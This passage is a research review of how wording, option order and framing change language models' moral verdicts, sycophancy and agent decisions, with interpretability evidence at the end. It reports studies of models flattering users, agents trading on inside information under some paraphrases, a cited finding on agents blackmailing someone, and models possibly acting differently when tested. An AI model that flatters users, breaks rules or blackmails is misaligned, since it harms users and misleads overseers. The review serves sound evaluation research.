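Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, traced a set of published moral preferences to how the options were arranged. In the Moral Machine experiment, people chose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Takemoto later gave similar dilemmas to language models and reported that most, like people, preferred to spare humans over pets and more lives over fewer.

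Oh and Demberg repeated this with Llama 2 7B on 50,000 dilemmas and got almost identical results. When they changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", the model chose "(B)" nearly every time it gave a valid answer, and almost all of its apparent preferences reversed.

Takemoto's program distributed the groups unevenly between the two answer options, so a model that always picked "(B)" showed preferences even though its choices did not depend on who was in the road. In dilemmas about age, the first option favoured the old 6,385 times and the young 2,071 times. A model that always took the first option would therefore have favoured the old in 76% of cases, and one that always took the second would have favoured the young just as often. In dilemmas that set passengers against pedestrians, each group's option was always in the same position.

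Oh and Demberg generated new dilemmas with the groups evenly distributed. On these, two versions of a model called OLMo chose "Case 2" in 99% and 96% of cases and showed almost no preference on most of the dimensions. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still showed some preferences, but many of these differed from the ones Takemoto had reported. The team then tested four open models with small changes to the prompt. The table gives the percentage of valid choices that changed:

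| Change to the prompt | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "(A)" and "(B)" replace the case numbers | 53.2 | 38.3 | 36.4 | 19.8 |
| The scenarios swap places | 51.7 | 78.2 | 43.1 | 19.3 |
| The case numbers swap places | 65.0 | 10.0 | 38.8 | 36.7 |
| A double bar separates the instructions from the cases | 25.4 | 11.5 | 28.2 | 10.9 |

They did not report a noise floor, so some of these changes may be random. The double bar gives a rough upper limit on the noise, since adding it is unlikely to make the answers more stable. For Llama 3.1 70B that limit is about 11%, so new labels and a new order both had some effect beyond noise.

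Only 12.6% of Llama 3.1 70B's choices stayed the same across all 16 versions of the prompt. This figure makes the model seem less consistent than it is, because a change in any one version is enough to exclude a choice. If each of 15 altered versions independently changed 10% of choices, only about 21% would stay the same in all of them.

The Mistral figures show why labels and positions need separate tests. Both figures fit a preference for one place on the page better than a preference for one label, which is how Oh and Demberg explain Mistral's pattern. A model that always chose "Case 1" would have switched scenarios when the case numbers swapped places, and Mistral rarely did.

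Oh and Demberg conclude that earlier findings about the moral judgments of language models cannot be upheld, and that the models lack the ability to reason about such dilemmas. The evidence against the Llama 2 findings is strong. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 took the balanced test but not the one with altered prompts, so less is known about how stable their remaining preferences are. The preferences for more lives and for humans over pets were also the most consistent in Llama 3.1 70B. When one option killed people and the other spared them, Oh and Demberg report high accuracy across the altered prompts, as one would expect if the format matters mainly in close cases.

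### Negation and the Syntactic Variation Index

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, changed the proposal that a model has to judge. They tested 23 models on 14 scenarios from fields such as medicine, finance and war. Each model received four proposals per scenario and had to agree or disagree. For a story about robbing a store to pay for medical care, the proposals would run roughly like this:

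- They should rob the store.
- They should not rob the store.
- They should get the medical care even if they have to rob the store.
- They should not get the medical care if they have to rob the store.

To compare the answers, Elkins and Chun converted each one into support for the robbery or opposition to it. Agreeing with a proposal that lacks "not" counts as support, and so does disagreeing with a proposal that contains it. They call this logical polarity normalization. They asked for each judgment 30 times and calculated the share of support for each proposal. The Syntactic Variation Index is the gap between the extremes:

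SVI = highest share of support − lowest share of support

If a model supports the robbery in 30%, 40%, 35% and 60% of its answers to the four proposals, the SVI is 0.30. A model that always supports or always opposes the robbery scores 0.

The index averaged 0.52 overall, with 0.81 for small open models and 0.36 for both the American and the Chinese commercial models. Individual models ranged from 0.00 for Gemini 3 Flash to 1.00 for OLMo 3 7B. Chance alone pushes the index above zero, because the index uses the largest gap among four estimates. With 30 answers per proposal, a model that chose each answer by coin toss would average about 0.19, just under the 0.2 that Elkins and Chun set as the limit for a robust model. The observed averages are well above that, so chance alone can't explain them.

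They attribute much of the instability to negation. On average, the small open models disagreed with "should not" proposals 80% of the time, which the index counts as support for the act. Elkins and Chun suggest that the models respond to "rob the store" and ignore the "not". Converting their published averages back into the answers the models gave suggests another explanation:

| Proposal | Small open models disagree | US commercial models disagree | Chinese commercial models disagree |
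|---|---|---|---|
| Should do it | 71% | 75% | 69% |
| Should not do it | 80% | 40% | 27% |
| Goal, even if it requires the act | 54% | 66% | 66% |
| Not the goal, if it requires the act | 97% | 61% | 49% |

The small open models mostly disagreed with both the "should" and "should not" versions of a proposal. If a model treated the two as exact opposites, its rates of disagreement with them would add up to 100%. They add up to 96% for the Chinese models, 115% for the American ones and 151% for the small open ones. In cases where a model judges against the act, this pattern could come from ignoring the word "not" or from a bias towards the word "disagree", which always came last in the question. Cases where the model clearly favours the act would distinguish these explanations, because a model that ignores "not" would agree with both proposals, while one biased towards "disagree" would still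 reject both.

It can also be consistent to reject both. A person who thinks an act is allowed but optional can deny that someone should do it and deny that they should not, yet the index would give that person the maximum score of 1. The proposals about goals are even less equivalent, since someone can oppose the robbery and still reject the claim that the family should go without medical care. The SVI measures how much the answers depend on the proposal, but some of that dependence may be reasonable.

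Reasoning helped, but not in every scenario. Elkins and Chun compared two pairs of related models, each with one reasoning model and one non-reasoning model. With reasoning, the average SVI for Grok 4.1 Fast fell from 0.48 to 0.23, but its SVI on the war scenarios rose from 0 to 0.57. The other pair improved less. They caution that the paired models may differ in more than reasoning. They also prompted every model to think through the ethics first, so none answered entirely without deliberation.

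### A "utilitarian turn" that depended on the prompt

Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in 2025 that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o, which does not reason before it answers. A utilitarian answer here accepts one death to prevent several. The researchers took this as evidence that reasoning makes models more utilitarian.

Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the experiment in March 2026 with four OpenAI models. The original prompt named the trolley problem without describing it and asked "Should I pull the lever?" Himmelreich also tried a prompt that described the case, and another that kept the name but asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible. The footbridge dilemma, where someone has to push a person to stop the trolley, had matching versions. These are the shares of "yes":

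| Dilemma | Model | Original | Case described | "Is it morally permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley | GPT-4o | 14% | 100% | 99% |
| Trolley | GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trolley | o3-mini (reasoning) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trolley | o3 (reasoning) | 86% | 94% | 97% |
| Footbridge | GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Footbridge | GPT-4o mini | 7% | 0% | 92% |
| Footbridge | o3-mini (reasoning) | 2% | 71% | 53% |
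| Footbridge | o3 (reasoning) | 5% | 43% | 9% |

On the trolley problem, the apparent difference between reasoning and other models arose because GPT-4o refused or gave no clear answer to 69% of the original prompts. Its remaining answers split about evenly between "yes" and "no". A score that counts only "yes" makes these non-answers look like moral objections to pulling the lever.

Himmelreich says that asking for advice ("Should I?") triggers a safety refusal. That can't be the whole explanation, because the prompt that described the case also asked "Should I?", and 100% of the answers were "yes". The request for advice seems to have caused refusals only when the prompt didn't describe the case.

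"Should I?" and "Is it permissible?" are also different questions. In the footbridge case, GPT-4o mini answered "yes" to the first 7% of the time and to the second 92% of the time. Someone who thinks pushing is allowed but would not recommend it could consistently give both answers. The model may not hold that view, though, since in one trolley test it kept answering "yes" after Himmelreich reversed what "yes" and "no" meant.

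The footbridge results give the original claim some support, since reasoning seems to make some difference in this dilemma for these models under some prompts. When the prompt described the case, the two reasoning models often accepted pushing and the other two never did. But on the original prompt, o3-mini refused to answer 86% of the time and o3 55% of the time, and many of those refusals became "no" when "no" was listed before "yes".

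Even an identical prompt gave different results on different days. GPT-4o answered "yes" to the original trolley question 30% of the time on 5 March and 14% on 14 March, although OpenAI's service reported the same model version. An estimate of random variation based on a single day's runs would not have included this change.

### Reversing a scale and reversing a statement

A rating scale can itself bias the answers. In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2024) asked 15 models how far they agreed with statements from a questionnaire designed for people. One statement was that it is sometimes necessary for innocent people to die as collateral damage if this saves more people overall. The researchers used six sets of instructions. Some asked for answers in numbers and others in words, and some reversed the scale so that 7 meant "strongly disagree" instead of "strongly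 agree".

Averaging over both directions cancels a preference for high or low numbers. If a model always answers 7, its converted answers are 7 on the normal scale and 1 on the reversed one. The average of 4 looks like a neutral opinion, but the spread shows that the model has no stable opinion. Marraffini and colleagues therefore discarded 5 of their 30 measurements because the answers varied too much.

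Most of the remaining models rejected statements in favor of harming some people to help others more firmly than human respondents did. Llama 3 70B, for example, averaged 2.02 on these statements, compared with 3.31 for humans. Many models were also more willing than humans to endorse statements that one should help everyone impartially, even at personal sacrifice.

Reversing the scale does not remove a tendency to agree or disagree with a statement regardless of what it claims. That requires changing the statement itself, for instance from "it is permissible to harm one person to save many" to "it is wrong to harm one person even to save many". A simple tendency to agree cannot explain the results for Gemini 1.0 Pro, which averaged 5.82 on impartial help and 1.65 on harm. A tendency to disagree is harder to rule out for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which averaged 3.15 and 1.53, both below the neutral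 point of 4.

### How far the criticism reaches

The criticism applies most strongly to claims that a model holds some moral view when the evidence comes from one form of question. Llama 2's supposed preference for old people and GPT-4o's supposed refusal to sacrifice one person for five both disappeared when the experimenters changed the format. Comparisons with people have the same weakness if the format affects people and models differently. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet exactly the questions that people had answered, which makes the comparison direct but doesn't remove any bias towards an option's label or position. The study includes supplementary checks for such biases.

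Experiments that rewrite the story but keep the question the same are less vulnerable to a constant pull towards "A" or "no", because that pull affects both versions of the story and can't produce a difference between them on its own. Several of the studies in earlier sections also averaged over both orders of the options, or asked for ratings or sums of money instead of a choice between two labels.

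The format can still distort the size of a shift. In the formula above, suppose again that m and s are both 0.2, and that a softened description lowers the model's stance from 0.8 to 0.2. If the format biases answers towards support, the share of support falls from 99% to 88%. If it biases them against support, the share falls from 95% to 50%. If two experimenters tested the same model on the same stories, but each used a different one of these formats, one would report an effect of 11 percentage points and the other 45.

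## Tests on everyday conflicts and agent tasks

People who consult a chatbot about right and wrong usually describe a quarrel and ask who was at fault. Several studies have tested how wording affects the answers. Others have tested agents, which are models that use software tools to take actions such as sending messages or placing trades. Wording can change what these agents do.

### Eleven rewrites of 2,939 posts

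In a March 2026 study, van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 2,939 r/AmItheAsshole posts from January to March 2025 and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write 11 new versions of each. Three versions had surface edits, such as an added remark about the weather. Six had persuasion cues, which are sentences meant to sway the verdict for or against the narrator. The other two, which the researchers call point-of-view changes, retold the story without the forum's slang, once in the first person and once in the third.

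Four other models made 129,156 judgments of the rewritten texts. The table shows how often their verdicts flipped, and how often three verdicts on the same original post were not unanimous (the noise floor).

| Model | Surface edits | Persuasion cues | Point of view | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% | 13.4% |
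| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% | 8.3% |

Some flips among the five possible verdicts matter little to the person asking. For example, a change from "the narrator is at fault" to "both are at fault" still blames the narrator. Overall, 12.4% of verdicts flipped, and 58% of those flips changed whether the narrator was blamed, which amounts to about 7% of all judgments. Such changes made up 28% of GPT-4.1's flips and 78% of Qwen's. Because the two models had similar overall flip rates, Qwen switched between blaming and not blaming the narrator about three times as often.

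Verdicts that blamed only the other party were the most stable, with a reported flip rate of 8.9%, compared with 29.8% for verdicts against the narrator and just over 50% for verdicts that blamed everyone or nobody. These rates are inconsistent with the overall rate of 12.4%. Verdicts against the other party made up 55.6% of the total, so even if all the rest had flipped at 29.8%, the overall rate would have been about 18%. The paper also gives a different rate, 30.2%, for verdicts that blamed nobody. Verdicts of shared or absent blame may well be the least stable, but it is unclear by how much.

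### The claim of innocence that backfired

Three of the persuasion cues work against the narrator: an expression of guilt, a report that other people disapproved, and an admission of having acted this way before. Reported disapproval had the largest effect of the three, raising the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. The other three cues are supposed to help the narrator, but one, a claim of innocence, raised that share by 1.9 points.

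Van Nuenen and Sachdeva illustrate this with a post by a man whose girlfriend often has severe anxiety after drinking caffeine. When she asked him to make her an Earl Grey tea, he asked if she was sure and tried to nudge her to change her mind. She felt judged, and worried that she could no longer talk to him if she became anxious later. He ended the post by asking whether he was wrong to question her decision. Three of the four models said that nobody was at fault, and the fourth blamed the girlfriend.

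The edited version replaced the closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" but left the man's actions unchanged. Three of the four models now blamed him alone. Claude called him "paternalistic", Qwen found him "judgmental and unsupportive", and DeepSeek wrote that he had not respected her autonomy.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the models treat self-criticism as honest and self-defence as suspicious. But the edit both removed the man's doubt and added a claim of innocence, and other edits of this type did the same. Gemini's instructions were to remove or replace statements such as "I probably overreacted", and in one printed example it deleted the sentence "I felt bad for blowing up". Remorse may affect how much blame someone deserves, and the models and annotators in Saim and Jiang's experiment judged acts more leniently when the narrator felt it. An experimenter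 could separate the two changes by only deleting the doubt in one version and only adding the claim in another.

The tea post was also unusually unstable. The models' verdicts on it flipped 26 times, 24 of them from clearing the man to blaming him. The claim of innocence accounts for three of the flips, and the rest came from other changes. If all 26 came from the 11 rewrites, which received 44 judgments in total, 59% of those judgments flipped. The models were probably close to blaming him from the start, so many small edits were enough to change their verdicts.

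### Whether the viewpoint or the question changed the verdict

In the main experiment, 24.3% of verdicts flipped after rewrites meant to change the viewpoint, but the viewpoint may not be the cause. Posts on r/AmItheAsshole are already in the first person, so the first-person rewrites kept the viewpoint and mainly removed references to the forum. In one example, the only change shown is from "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" to "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?" Most of the effect appeared even without a change of viewpoint, since 21.3% of verdicts flipped after the first-person rewrites, compared with 27.3% after the third-person ones.

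The appendix suggests another cause. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used a different evaluation prompt for each format:

| Version of the post | What the prompt asked for | Labels for blaming or clearing the narrator |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Evaluate a post from the subreddit and decide whether the poster is "the asshole" | YTA, NTA |
| First person | Analyze an ethical dilemma and give a clear judgment | At_Fault, Not_At_Fault |
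| Third person | Analyze an ethical dilemma and decide whether the main person is "the asshole" | Main_At_Fault, Others_At_Fault |

The methods section mentions these format-specific prompts, although another passage describes the instructions as identical. A changed verdict may therefore be due to the story, the labels or the rest of the prompt. The forum's own labels could easily affect the result, because a model trained on many of its threads may have learned how often people there answer "NTA". The surface edits and persuasion cues kept the forum format, so this problem does not affect them.

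The 24.3% measures the combined effect of a new text and a new prompt. The same is true of the finding that 37.9% of dilemmas were stable under surface edits but flipped after a change of viewpoint. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could submit the original post with the neutral prompt and the rewritten post with the forum's prompt.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also report that the models explained their verdicts more confidently after these rewrites. They measured confidence by counting words such as "clearly", subtracting the number of words such as "perhaps", and dividing by the length of the explanation. The third-person versions raised this score by 0.082 per 100 words, or about one more confident word in every 1,200, which a reader would hardly notice in a single paragraph.

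### Changing only the request

In another experiment, van Nuenen and Sachdeva kept the posts the same and varied how they asked for a verdict. The standard request asked for the verdict first and then an explanation. One alternative reversed this order, and another put the instructions in the system message, a separate part of the prompt that developers use for standing instructions. A third gave the model only the post and let it reply freely.

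On 100 unaltered posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and putting the instructions in the system message changed 22.5%. The effect of the system message ranged from 11% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 39% for GPT-4.1. According to the paper, the instructions themselves stayed the same, but the printed system-message prompt has shorter definitions of the labels. Free replies differed from the standard verdict in 55% of cases. The model that sorted these replies matched each human annotator only about half the time, so sorting errors probably caused many of the differences.

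Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's comparison does not establish their conclusion that the way of asking matters more than any change to the text, because the two experiments used different mixes of posts. For the experiment that varied the way of asking, they chose posts so that GPT-4.1's four main verdicts were equally common. The most stable verdict, blaming the other party, made up a quarter of this sample but more than half of the main one. The same change of wording would therefore have flipped more verdicts in this sample than in the main one.

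The abstract also reports that only 35.7% of cases received the same verdict under all three ways of asking, but this figure appears to include the free replies. When all three requests prescribed a set of labels, each model gave the same verdict in 59% to 68% of cases. Verdicts still differed often, but much less than the abstract suggests.

Having the models reason first made their verdicts only slightly more consistent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three labelled requests in 67.8% of cases, and in 69.2% with extended reasoning switched on. DeepSeek V3 did so in 58.6% of cases, and DeepSeek R1, the reasoning model built on it, in 61.3%. The reasoning models reconsidered their first opinion more often in cases where their verdicts differed between requests, probably because hard cases cause both the reconsidering and the inconsistency.

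The models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of cases when given the standard request, but in only 9.2% of their free replies. The sorting model classed another 21% of the free replies as having no verdict, though it used this category about twice as often as human annotators did. Someone who tells a chatbot about a quarrel may want comfort or advice, and a sympathetic reply need not mean that the model thinks they were right, but the person may well take it that way.

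### Siding with the narrator

A sycophantic model agrees with users or flatters them at the expense of an honest answer. Tests that only reword one person's account cannot detect sycophancy, because a model that judged every narrator blameless would have a flip rate of zero on all 11 rewrites.

Telling the same story from the other side can reveal whether a model flatters the narrator. According to van Nuenen and Sachdeva, Cheng and colleagues (2025) presented models with opposing accounts of the same conflicts, and the models affirmed both sides in nearly half of the cases. Those answers can be consistent if neither person did anything wrong, but not if the model tells each person that the other is to blame. For the test to work, the two accounts must also contain the same facts. People describing their own quarrel leave out different things, so a model that judges each account as given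 may reach opposite verdicts without flattering anyone.

Another way to detect sycophancy is to compare models with people who read the same account. A team led by Cheng published such a comparison of 11 models in March 2026. Euronews' *Studie* (2026) reports that the models affirmed users' behaviour 49% more often than people did. This increase is relative, so if people affirmed 40% of the accounts, the models would have affirmed about 60%. Krone's *Künstliche Intelligenz stimmt Nutzern zu oft zu* adds that the models sided with the poster in 51% of a set of Reddit cases in which the forum had unanimously condemned the poster. A model with no leaning towards the narrator would be unlikely to disagree with a unanimous forum half the time, even though forum users can be wrong.

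The team also had more than 2,400 people discuss conflicts with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic one became less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) notes that people still preferred the agreeable chatbots, which gives companies a reason to keep them that way.

#### Asking for reassurance

Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, tested whether a sentence about the user's state of mind makes a model more likely to take the user's side. They gave nine open models, from 3 to 70 billion parameters, each situation in eight versions. One version was neutral. Six opened with a line in which the user sounded confident, sounded unsure, asked for reassurance, said that others agreed, expressed distress or invited a different view. The eighth told the model to judge independently. One of their three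 datasets consisted of Reddit posts whose narrators the forum had blamed, so a model that answered "not at fault" took the narrator's side.

Their measure of instability is the share of pairs of versions in which the model takes the user's side in one and not in the other. Eight versions form 28 pairs. If the model takes the user's side in m of the eight, then

instability = m(8 − m) / 28

The score is 0 if the model always or never takes the user's side, and reaches its maximum of 16/28, or 0.57, when the model does so in half of the versions. Noise also raises the score. A model that took the user's side at random 10% of the time, regardless of the version, would average 0.18, so the score should be compared with a noise floor estimated from repeated runs.

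The direction of the changes is more informative than this score. Asking for reassurance or expressing distress often made the models more likely to side with the user, including on the Reddit posts. Neither is evidence that the user acted well. A distressed user may need a gentler reply, but Huang and colleagues argue that only the tone should change, not the judgment.

They also cite work by Dubois and colleagues (2026) suggesting that models are more sycophantic when users make statements or sound certain. In the tea case, a confident statement had the opposite effect. The role given to the model may explain the difference. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's prompt told the model to evaluate a stranger's post, so there was no user to be sycophantic toward, whereas in an ordinary chat the narrator is the user. The free replies in their study fit this explanation, since the models blamed the narrator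 much less often when they weren't asked to act as a judge. Nobody seems to have tested the same claim of innocence in both roles.

#### The Würzburg test

In November 2026, researchers at the Technical University of Applied Sciences Würzburg-Schweinfurt reported a test using 192 messages. In these messages, users justify their manipulative, self-centred or ruthless behaviour and ask for approval, for example with "That's just clever, isn't it?" The messages cover family, friendship, romantic relationships, work and society, at three levels of severity. According to idw's *Manipulativ, selbstbezogen, rücksichtslos* (2026), another model and human experts sorted the replies into refusals, endorsements, corrections and mixed reactions.

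GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 objected to the manipulative behaviour in about nine out of ten cases, according to the Bulgarian broadcaster BNT. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never endorsed it, and if the 192 messages are typical of their kind, its true rate is probably below 1.6%. Qwen3 endorsed nearly 15% of it. All four models had newer successors by the time of the report.

All the models reliably criticised clear wrongdoing but were less discerning in subtler cases. In one such case, a user describes telling their parents about a brother's risky investments and a sister's impulsive spending. Qwen3 called this healthy and mature, while Claude pointed out warning signs. The researchers consider the behaviour manipulative because it makes the siblings look bad. But the user says the parents asked and the answers were honest, so a reader could reasonably disagree. A model that endorses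 it may have flattered the user or judged a borderline case differently from the researchers.

Varying the severity of the behaviour tests whether the models' judgments are sensitive to it, and the models passed this test at the severe end. The published results do not show how much the self-justification mattered, because measuring its effect would require describing the same behaviour without excuses or a request for approval. Each test consisted of one message and one reply, whereas a real user can keep arguing after the first objection.

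### From judgments to actions

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* tested whether wording also affects what an agent does. It used a scenario by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2024), in which a model plays a trading agent that can break the rules by acting on inside information. It separately varied seven features that should not matter to the decision: the names of the agent, its manager, the company and the stock, the formatting, the names of the tools, and the wording. Of two further classes of change, one changed the tools and wording together and the other changed everything at once.

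They ran each version 300 times on seven models. Four sometimes traded on the tip, and how often they did so depended heavily on the version. The gap between the versions with the highest and lowest rates was 88.7 percentage points for Llama 3.3 70B, 71.3 for Mistral Small 3.2, 70.7 for DeepSeek V3.1 and 48.7 for Qwen3 235B. When the researchers repeated a batch of 300 runs on identical text, the rate varied by only 3 to 10 points.

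A spread depends on the two most extreme versions and tends to grow as researchers add versions. The study therefore also used Cramér's V, which is 0 if the decision is unrelated to the version and 1 if the version completely determines it. Averaged over the four models, V was 0.11 to 0.16 when the name of the agent, manager, stock or tools changed. It was 0.20 to 0.25 for changes to the company's name and the formatting, and above 0.53 for every class of wording changes.

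The smaller effects are in one way more troubling, because a stock's name has no bearing on whether insider trading is acceptable. A complete paraphrase has a much larger effect but may change how urgent the tip sounds or how firmly the company forbids such trades. The researchers say they kept the decision and its trade-offs the same, but they do not describe an independent check of the texts.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* also cites two related findings. Sehwag and colleagues (2025) made agents more likely to do dangerous things by giving tools harmless-sounding names. That change may be relevant to the agent's decision, because an agent learns what a tool does partly from its name. Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that calling an agent "the AI system" instead of using a name affected its tendency to blackmail someone more than removing the conflict between its goals did.

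#### Two explanations for the zeros

Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B did not trade on the tip in any version. Either they reject insider trading however it is described, or they learned in training to refuse this particular scenario, which was public before their release. Every version had the same underlying structure, so a model that had learned the scenario could recognise it even when the company name changed.

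The researchers therefore wrote three new scenarios and tested nine models, most of them newer than the first seven. In one scenario, an agent detects a chemical leak but has orders to wait for a legal review before it intervenes. In another, an agent can recommend a more expensive smart-home plan to a confused elderly customer. In the third, a customer of a financial service asks what happens to their data, and the agent can either answer or refer them to the privacy policy. Both options are defensible in each scenario. The researchers wrote five paraphrases at each of five levels of severity, with higher levels meaning, for example, a larger spill or a higher price, and ran each combination 100 times.

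They scored four properties from the results:

- Stability (S) is high if paraphrases do not change how often the agent acts.
- Monotonicity (M) is high if the rate moves in only one direction, or stays the same, as the severity rises.
- Decisiveness (D) is high if the rate at each level is close to 0% or 100%.
- Pareto viability (P) is high if the agent takes the better option once added facts have settled the dilemma, for example when a manager permits the intervention.

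The overall score is their geometric mean:

C = (S × M × D × P)^(1/4), with P counted as 0 if it is negative

This formula penalises an agent that always does the same thing. Such an agent has perfect stability, monotonicity and decisiveness, but it is right in only half of the settled cases, so P and therefore C are 0. However, the formula also gives 0 to an agent that acts exactly half the time under every paraphrase and at every level. That agent is unpredictable, but its behaviour does not depend on the wording.

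| Model | Chemical leak | Data question | Smart-home plan | Widest spread between paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 88 points |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 55 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 99 points |
| Llama 3.3 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 73 points |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 46 points |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 86 points |
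| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 77 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 75 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 97 points |

The last column gives each model's largest gap between paraphrases at any level of any scenario, which is the worst of 15 results. Chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than 25 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the action almost every time under one paraphrase and almost never under another, although the stakes were the same. These models also responded to relevant facts. Claude recommended the smart-home plan 96% of the time at the lowest price and 2% at the highest.

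Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had the two widest spreads, although earlier models from the same companies never traded on the tip. Models from these companies are therefore not stable in every scenario, but this doesn't explain why the earlier ones refused. Insider trading is plainly against the rules, while reasonable people could choose either option in the new scenarios, and a model may be firm about clear wrongs but easily swayed in dilemmas. An unpublished scenario with a clear violation would be a better test, because if the three models still refused under every wording, it would be hard to attribute their refusals to having seen the scenario before.

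*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* concludes that current agents lack a policy coherent enough for alignment to be a meaningful goal. That goes well beyond the evidence, which comes from three scenarios. In one of them, four of the nine models scored 0.98 or higher. The results do support a narrower warning that testing an agent on one version of a scenario can give a badly misleading estimate of its behavior on another.

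### What a simulation cannot show

The agents in these experiments received a scripted history that ended at a single decision, and a program checked whether the next message contained a particular action. In a full task, an agent might ask a colleague, look up the rules or notice its mistake, but it might also reason its way to a worse decision. A deployed system may have a spending limit or require a person's approval, which can stop a bad decision from doing harm. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

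Violation rates from simulations do not estimate how often deployed agents break the rules, because the experiments were not designed to measure how often those agents receive an illegal tip or face a chemical leak. The rates can also change with the model's temperature setting. With identical text, DeepSeek V3.1 traded on the tip in 5.3% of runs at a temperature of zero and 53.3% at 0.6.

The researchers argue that a model whose decisions are unstable in a controlled test will not become stable in a less controlled setting. This is plausible for agents that read emails and documents by many different people. But an agent could behave quite consistently if a company uses one fixed set of instructions for every task. The company might then not know whether its wording produces a low or high rate of violations. To find out, it would have to test the exact instructions it uses, and test them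 again after each change.

The simulations also can't show whether the wording changed the agent's moral judgment, because the researchers recorded only what it did. A model might condemn insider trading under every description and still trade on the tip under some of them. An experimenter could measure its judgment by cutting off each transcript just before the decision, showing it to the same model in a fresh session, and asking how wrong the trade would be.

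## Evidence from inside the networks, and attempts to reduce the effect

Most of the experiments so far recorded only models' answers. Researchers who have a model's weights can also examine and change the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Several teams have done this to find out where in that computation wording affects a judgment, and some have tried to weaken the effect.

### Reading a signal and showing that the model uses it

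A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called the hidden state, and the model computes its answer from the hidden state of the last token. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on hidden states. It learns a weight for each number and predicts, for example, "sympathetic account" if the weighted sum exceeds a threshold. If it predicts correctly on texts it wasn't trained on, the hidden state contains information about the framing.

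The logit lens estimates which answer a model favours partway through its computation. In its last step, a model gives each possible next token a score, or logit, by multiplying the final hidden state by a list of weights for that token. The logit lens applies this last step to an earlier hidden state h:

lean towards "Yes" = (weights for "Yes" − weights for "No") · h

The dot means multiplying corresponding numbers and adding up the results. The lens can be inaccurate for early layers, because their output normally passes through many more layers before the last step.

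Probes and the logit lens leave the model unchanged. Steering adds a chosen list of numbers, called a direction, to the hidden state while the model runs:

h* = h + αw

Here w is the direction and α sets the strength. In activation patching, researchers copy some of a model's activations from a run on one text into a run on another. If the answer changes, the copied activations affect it.

A probe alone cannot show that a detail affects a model's judgment. A probe could probably tell from the hidden states for the heater story whether the text mentions a mild Tuesday, even in a model whose judgment ignores the weather. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) found a real case of this in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. They trained classifiers to tell whether a phrase called for a judgment of morality, prudence, etiquette, beauty or evidence. The classifiers read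 the output of attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens. They were right 83% of the time both with ten heads that strongly affect moral verdicts and with ten heads chosen at random.

### Framing before and after instruction tuning

*Decoded but Unused* (2026), an anonymous draft under review at an ICML workshop, reports that a model can contain information about framing long before the framing affects its judgment. The researchers compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. They took 100 dilemmas from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*, wrote a sympathetic and a condemning account of each, and measured how strongly each version favoured "Yes" over "No" when asked whether the actions were justified.

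| Measure | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy at the best layer | 92% | 97% |
| Average shift towards "Yes" in the sympathetic account, in logits | 0.04 | 12.18 |
| Dilemmas that shifted towards "Yes" | 51% | 83% |
| Alignment at layer 25 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

A shift of 12 logits is enormous. It is the difference between an even split and odds of about 160,000 to one.

The last row compares two directions. The framing direction f is the average hidden state after the sympathetic accounts minus the average after the condemning ones. The judgment direction j is the weights for "Yes" minus the weights for "No". Their alignment is the cosine of the angle between them:

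alignment = (f · j) / (length of f × length of j)

An alignment of 0 means that moving along the framing direction does not directly change the lean towards "Yes". At layer 25, the alignment was 8.4 times larger in the tuned model, but that ratio is sensitive to small changes because it divides by a number close to zero. The ratio between the two versions' highest alignments is 6.0. Even in the tuned model, the two directions are about 72 degrees apart.

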